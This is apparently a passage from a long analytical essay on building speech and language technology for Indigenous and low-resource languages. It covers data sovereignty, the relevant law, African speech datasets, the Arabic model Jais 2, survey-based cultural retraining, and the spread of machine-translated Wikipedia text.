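Scientists have good reasons for wanting open data. Outsiders can't check Te Hiku's 10% error rate without its test recordings, and speakers of related languages might build better tools if they had its 5,000 hours of recordings. New Zealand taxpayers also funded some of the work. Te Hiku has benefited from openness too, because its first recogniser used DeepSpeech, which the Mozilla Foundation's developers had released for anyone to use.

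Te Hiku acknowledges that open-source technology is important, but says most Indigenous people lack the resources to take advantage of it. If it published everything, a large company could build a product within weeks, while a small iwi without engineers would gain nothing. Mahelona compares open data to national parks, which governments justified as a public good when they took the land. The comparison is overstated, because publishing a copy of a recording doesn't deprive anyone of the original as taking land does. But the point about who benefits is right, and many of the people in old recordings never chose to release them, whereas people who release code usually have.

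Checking a result doesn't require publishing the data. Medical researchers often study patient records under agreements that forbid copying them. Te Hiku could keep its test recordings private and let outsiders send in software to be scored on them, which would show whether the 10% figure is correct and how Whisper compares. It is reasonable to expect any group that publishes research to be open about its methods, errors and funding, but asking it to hand over its recordings is a much bigger demand.

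### What the law requires

International law recognises Indigenous peoples' claim to control their knowledge but does little to enforce it. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) gives them the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their traditional knowledge and their intellectual property in it. Under Article 11, states are to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. But the declaration isn't a treaty, and its effect in court depends largely on national law. Paterson and Phillips report in *As climate and conflict collide, Indigenous leaders confront overlapping crises* (2026) that the UN's expert body on Indigenous rights had AI on the agenda for its July 2026 meeting, but the body's recommendations don't bind companies either.

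In 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted a treaty that, once enough countries ratify it, will require patent applicants to disclose where they got genetic resources and the traditional knowledge associated with them. A company that trains a model on songs or speech usually isn't applying for a patent based on either, so the treaty wouldn't affect it.

Ordinary copyright law may apply to training, but it often gives the decision to the wrong person. In the European Union, companies may generally mine works that are lawfully accessible online unless the rights holder opts out. The rights holder of an old recording may be a broadcaster or a university, in which case the singer's family can't opt out. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which is roughly what Mahelona asked for. But under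 the European Commission's guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, so the rule probably doesn't apply to Whisper.

New Zealand has not filled this gap in its law. In 2011 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, recommended a commission that could hear objections to the use of treasured Māori works, but the government didn't have to follow its recommendation. A community's most dependable protection is therefore to keep its recordings itself and release them only under contract. This protects recordings held in an archive in Kaitāia, but not a song that someone posted online years ago.

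## What projects to widen the data have achieved

Keeping recordings in a local archive protects them, but it doesn't give anyone software that works in their language. Projects that aim to provide such software have mostly used four methods: collecting speech or text from speakers, building a model for one region, retraining an existing model on survey answers, and producing new text with translation software.

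A project can succeed in one respect and fail in another. A chatbot might answer a sorghum cooperative in fluent Swahili but give the wrong planting date. It might also give the right date even though the farmers had no say in what it learned from them. Evaluations therefore need to measure fluency, accuracy and community control separately.

### Masakhane

Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine-learning researchers. *Masakhane* (2020) describes an open, online, continent-wide effort to build translation software for African languages. Someone who wanted to translate from Fon into French, for example, could train a model with shared code and post the results for others to improve. The founding paper lists its authors in random order after the symbol ∀ ("for all"), which stands for the whole community. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine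 Translation* (2020) has authors from Google Research and the University of Pretoria, as well as from South Africa's parliament and a Nigerian college of dental technology.

The method is cheap and spread quickly. *Lanfrica* (2020), which describes a database of this research, counts over 35 translation results for more than 29 languages by February 2020, from just over 25 contributors. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) puts the total at more than 38 languages within about two years. These counts are a poor measure of fluency, because a poor Fon translation model counts as much as a good Swahili one. The gain in control is clearer, since mostly African researchers chose the languages and published the results.

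### Thousands of hours of speech

Speech data costs more to collect than text. Older collections of African speech were small or very uneven across languages. *Voice of a Continent* (2025) lists one with less than six hours in each of its four languages, and another with 1,354 hours of Kinyarwanda but only 107 of Swahili, which has far more speakers.

African Next Voices, a project funded by the Gates Foundation, is larger than earlier speech-data projects. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) puts its total at more than 9,000 hours, which teams in different countries collected and host separately. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African team's 3,000 hours in seven languages. The team recruited speakers through advertisements, community groups and universities, tested their command of the language, and checked their identity to prevent fraud. The speakers recorded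 themselves at home in sessions of up to 20 minutes. Reviewers then checked the recordings, and trained annotators transcribed them.

Some of the speech is spontaneous, given in response to prompts. Teams of speakers wrote at least 2,000 prompts for each language, directly in that language, and learned to add "and why?" to questions such as "What is your favourite fruit?" The rest is read aloud from sources such as a farming magazine and manuals for goat keepers. To sort those sources by topic, the researchers translated them into English and had GPT-4 classify them, so even this dataset depended on English at one stage.

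Training on the recordings cut the word error rate of a version of Whisper from 223% to 13% in Setswana and from 190% to 12% in Xitsonga. (The rate can pass 100% because software can add words that nobody said.) After this training, the model had an error rate of 29% on an older collection of read speech, while a model trained on the older collection had an error rate of 71% on the new recordings.

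Extra recordings help less as a dataset grows. Marivate and colleagues trained the same model on 50, 150 and 250 hours of recordings in each of seven languages. The average error rate fell from 26.9% to 19.6% and then to 17.9%, so the first extra 100 hours reduced it about four times as much as the second. A funder who can pay for 200 hours would probably do more good by recording two neglected languages than by doubling the data for one.

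*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection, covering 27 languages, from Google and five African partners. It took more than three years to gather. Speakers described pictures in their own words, which produced about 14,100 hours of speech in 19 of the languages, but the partners transcribed only 2,340 hours of it. Diack and colleagues then trained three models separately on each of the 19 languages.

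| Model | Average word error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large-v3 | 122.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 98.1% | 43.4% |
| MMS-1B | 51.2% | 42.3% |

The gain is slightly larger than the last row shows. MMS, a Meta model, did not support two of the languages, so its first figure covers 17 languages and its second covers 19. On the same 17, its error rate falls to about 40%.

The retrained Gemma model still gets four words in ten wrong, though many of the mistakes don't change the meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the transcripts on how much of the meaning they kept, and the average was 0.74, where 1 means all of it. Native speakers gave similar scores to the 99 transcripts they checked, in Akan and Amharic, but nobody checked Gemini's scores in the other 17 languages.

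Training data can't make up for an unsuitable model. After training on Malagasy, Whisper got stuck repeating words, as in "ny ny ny", in about 87% of its transcripts and had an error rate of 106%. Gemma, trained on the same recordings, had an error rate of 23%. Whisper also breaks each character of the Amharic script into pieces, and more than half of its Amharic transcripts contained corrupted characters even after training.

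### Whose voices, and on what terms

These datasets leave out many speakers of the languages they cover. In the South African dataset, people aged 18 to 29 supplied 66% of the clips and people over 60 supplied 0.4%. For three of its seven languages, the dataset includes no speakers over 60. Software trained on these clips may work better for younger speakers than for older ones.

Some of the narrowness is deliberate. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) describes 612 hours of speech in Bambara, a language of Mali, from 512 people. The collectors stayed in the south of the country, fairly near the capital, and kept accents similar to make training simpler. They acknowledge that a representative dataset would include regional accents and speech that mixes languages. Cultural and security constraints also left the numbers of men and women unbalanced. This is a sensible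 way to get a first working model, as long as nobody tests it only on the same accents and then claims that it works for Bambara in general.

The way researchers ask for speech also matters. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) explains that many Indigenous Australians find direct questions awkward or offensive, and may answer "yes" to one they haven't fully understood. A list of prompts could therefore produce clean recordings of misleading answers. The paper recommends "yarning", in which a group tells stories together. It also warns against involving Indigenous people without giving them authority, and notes that they rarely control the budgets.

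The African papers are vague about pay. Diack and colleagues describe the transcribers' pay as "well above the local hourly average", and Marivate and colleagues report that pay varied by language, but neither gives an amount. Readers therefore can't compare these rates with the $1.32 an hour that data labellers earned in Nairobi.

Owning data gives less control over its use once the data is openly licensed. Google's partners kept full ownership of the recordings, but the collection is available under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use it, even commercially, if they credit the source. An owner who has granted that licence can't later refuse a company or charge it a fee. The South African team chose the same licence and added a statement against voice cloning, but the licence forbids extra legal restrictions, so the statement may be little more than a request.

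Marivate and colleagues admit that licences like this can undermine community ownership, and they point to two newer ones. The Nwulite Obodo licence sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users elsewhere. The Esethu licence puts revenue back into new data and local jobs. A South African dataset already uses it, but that dataset has only nine hours of speech. Nobody yet knows whether a large company would pay for 3,000 hours on such terms or use free data instead.

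### An Arabic model that learned mostly from other text

*Jais 2* (2026) describes two open models that a university in Abu Dhabi and the companies Inception and Cerebras built mainly for Arabic. The larger has 70 billion parameters. The developers trained both from scratch on up to 64 of Cerebras's specialised computers, which few language communities could afford.

The developers collected 624 billion tokens of Arabic, but Arabic made up only 28% of the first and longest stage of training. General English web text made up 40%, mathematics 20%, code 10% and synthetic text 2%. The English text was included partly to improve results in Arabic, and the developers chose from three English web collections the one that gave the best Arabic scores at the largest trial size. In a trial of the last stage of training, a mix with 80% Arabic scored 43.00% on Arabic tests and a mix with 20% Arabic scored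 42.66%. They chose the mix with 20% Arabic, which did better in English.

Those tests were Arabic versions of English benchmarks such as HellaSwag, so it is not surprising that extra Arabic text made little difference. It might have helped more on a test of Omani etiquette.

The model is clearly better at Arabic than general open models of similar size. It averaged 79.4% on six sets of multiple-choice questions, compared with 74.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 71.2% for Qwen2.5 72B. Both of those models date from 2024, however, and newer ones may do as well or better.

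The model's knowledge of Arab culture is uneven. On a test of 1,597 questions about cooking, it identified where dishes came from 85% of the time, while Llama 3.3 managed 58%. But it correctly answered only 50% of the questions on religious dietary and fasting rules, while Gemma 3, a smaller general model from Google, answered 83% correctly.

Arabic also has a dominant variety, the formal Arabic used in most writing. The developers collected about 600 million tokens of text in 17 dialects, which is 0.1% of their Arabic data. Some of the remaining web text is presumably in dialect too. Moving control from California to Abu Dhabi doesn't give Moroccans any more say over how a model writes Moroccan Arabic, though it may matter a good deal to Arab governments and companies.

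Sarvam's Indian model scored lower than Gemma 4 on textbook questions about India, which is another reason not to assume that a regional model will answer questions about its region most accurately.

### Teaching a model a country's answers

Retraining an existing model on survey answers is far cheaper. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an attempt that took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers asked models how important God is in life, from 1 to 10, while telling them to answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education. They used 63 such descriptions, or personas, from China, Slovakia and the United States, and asked each question 100 times. They then compared the model's answers with those of real people using

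$$\hat{W}_1=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|,$$

in which $F_P(k)$ is the share of people who answered $k$ or lower and $F_Q(k)$ is the model's share. The score is 0 if the two sets of answers match and 1 if everybody says 1 and the model always says 10.

The researchers trained each model on answers from the five groups whose personas it matched worst, using other questions and leaving out religion. For Bielik, a Polish model, all five personas were American, and the distance between its answers and real ones fell by 16.8% on average. But its results got 50.2% worse for the 23 Chinese personas, and 251% worse for poorly educated Chinese men over 65. The training had apparently taught Bielik to give higher numbers for every persona. Results for Slovak personas improved by 10.4% without any training on Slovak answers, because Slovaks are about as religious as Americans.

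The same training failed on a small version of Qwen. Its five worst personas were all Chinese, and training on Chinese answers moved it 13.9% further from them. The researchers suspect that earlier tuning had made Qwen less likely to call God unimportant, but its small size could also explain the failure. The experiment used only one test question and three countries, so it can't show that survey training always shifts errors from one group to another, but it gives anyone who tries the method reason to check the groups they weren't trying to help.

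The training examples could also encourage stereotyping, because they gave only the group's most common answer to each question. Suppose 40% of a group answer 10, 30% answer 5 and 30% answer 1. A model that learned perfectly from these examples would always answer 10, which is a distance of 0.47 from the group. A model that always answered 5 would describe the group more accurately, at a distance of 0.36.

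Training on the whole spread of answers would fix that, but matching a country's spread is only sometimes the right aim. It makes sense for a charity predicting how people will respond to a health campaign, but much less sense for a chatbot giving advice. In the survey, 52% of Chinese respondents gave God the lowest score, and a Chinese woman who prays every day gains nothing from a chatbot that assumes she agrees with them. It would respect her more to ask what she believes. A survey average also gives people no way to object to how a developer uses it, which they would have with some control over the project.

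### Translated text and small Wikipedias

Developers can search for more existing text before creating new text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* describes combining seven collections of Arabic web text. After cleaning, they held 301 billion tokens, but only 178 billion remained once the researchers removed near-copies. Nearly all the text from PDF files was new, whereas between a third and a half of the documents from most of the general web collections were copies. A new kind of source therefore adds more than another crawl. The researchers also trained better models when they used only pages that at least two collections had kept. That rule takes little computation and works in any language, but it would remove the sorghum page if only one crawler had found it.

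Developers can translate text from other languages when they can't find enough in the one they need. *Jais 2* describes translating English instructions and replies into Arabic, including Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, because there were too few Arabic ones. Translated text can make a model more fluent in Moroccan Arabic, but it adds few facts about Morocco. Synthetic text also has limits. The model's developers generated large numbers of prompts with detailed constraints, and found that adding more eventually stopped improving its ability to follow instructions.

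Bad translations can also do lasting damage through Wikipedia. An editor who doesn't speak a language runs an English article through a machine translator and posts the result on that language's Wikipedia. Crawlers collect it, and developers tend to treat Wikipedia as clean text. The next machine translator is then trained on the last one's mistakes, and another editor uses it to write more articles. By 2025 Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic Wikipedia, was asking for it to be closed because people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, often with translation software.

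Such pages can be a tiny share of the text in a large language, but in a small one Wikipedia may be a big part of all the text online. The pages can also do harm in a second way, because FineWeb2 uses each language's Wikipedia to set some of the limits that other pages must meet. A website written by a Greenlander could then be excluded because its language doesn't resemble the bad Greenlandic on Wikipedia.

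Saied Alshahrani and colleagues have shown that a great many articles in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia were produced by filling templates with English material. *Jais 2* used that Wikipedia to make examples of translation between Egyptian Arabic, formal Arabic and English. The worst articles may have been filtered out, but the Wikipedia is a questionable guide to how Egyptians write.

### Would larger models close the gap anyway?

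General models keep improving in small languages as well as large ones, so one could reasonably think these projects are unnecessary. *Jais 2* includes some evidence for this view in a translation test of short everyday sentences. The scores below are BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how far a translation shares words and phrases with a human translation.

| Translation | Jais 2 70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
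| Levantine Arabic to English | 34.20 | 39.73 |
| Moroccan Arabic to English | 24.24 | 36.81 |
| Algerian Arabic to English | 18.98 | 33.32 |
| English to Levantine Arabic | 19.95 | 10.51 |
| English to Moroccan Arabic | 13.71 | 8.40 |
| English to Algerian Arabic | 1.91 | 8.09 |

GPT-5, a general model from 2025, translated all three dialects into English better than the specialist model did. The specialist model was better at writing Levantine and Moroccan Arabic but much worse at writing Algerian, probably because its developers had trained it on other sentences from the same collection in Levantine and Moroccan but not Algerian. Its lead in those two dialects may therefore come more from training on that collection than from a general ability to write dialects. Models newer than GPT-5 have probably widened the lead over the specialist model in reading dialects and may have caught up with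 it in writing them.

The speech recognition model MMS learned over a thousand languages, mostly from recordings of religious texts and without any of Google's new African speech. Before training on that speech, it got about half the words right, and the new recordings improved it much less than they improved Whisper. Wide language coverage accounted for a good part of MMS's accuracy, though not for Dagbani or Ikposo, which it did not cover.

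But large general models also depend on the local projects they are supposed to replace. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a Meta model for more than 1,600 languages. Its developers point to African Next Voices as a source of speech data made by partners, and they paid for community recording through Mozilla's Common Voice and a Nigerian project. The model's success is therefore poor evidence that large models can work without local data collection. A fair test would be to train two models of the same size, one with the community recordings and one without, and compare them in the same languages.

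The evidence is less clear for factual knowledge than for fluency. Leading models can now predict fairly well how people in a named country answer surveys, without any regional project, whereas older models that wrote good Igbo mostly invented their explanations of Igbo customs. Newer models will cover more of what people have written down, but extra computing can't supply a custom that nobody has recorded. Someone would still have to ask people about it, and they could refuse.

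Progress of this kind also doesn't change who controls the technology. Meta released its speech model openly, so speakers of a small language could keep using a copy if the company lost interest, and could retrain it if they had the engineers and recordings. But they couldn't make Meta fix a dialect that the next version got wrong, whereas Te Hiku could delay releasing its own model until it handled northern Māori.
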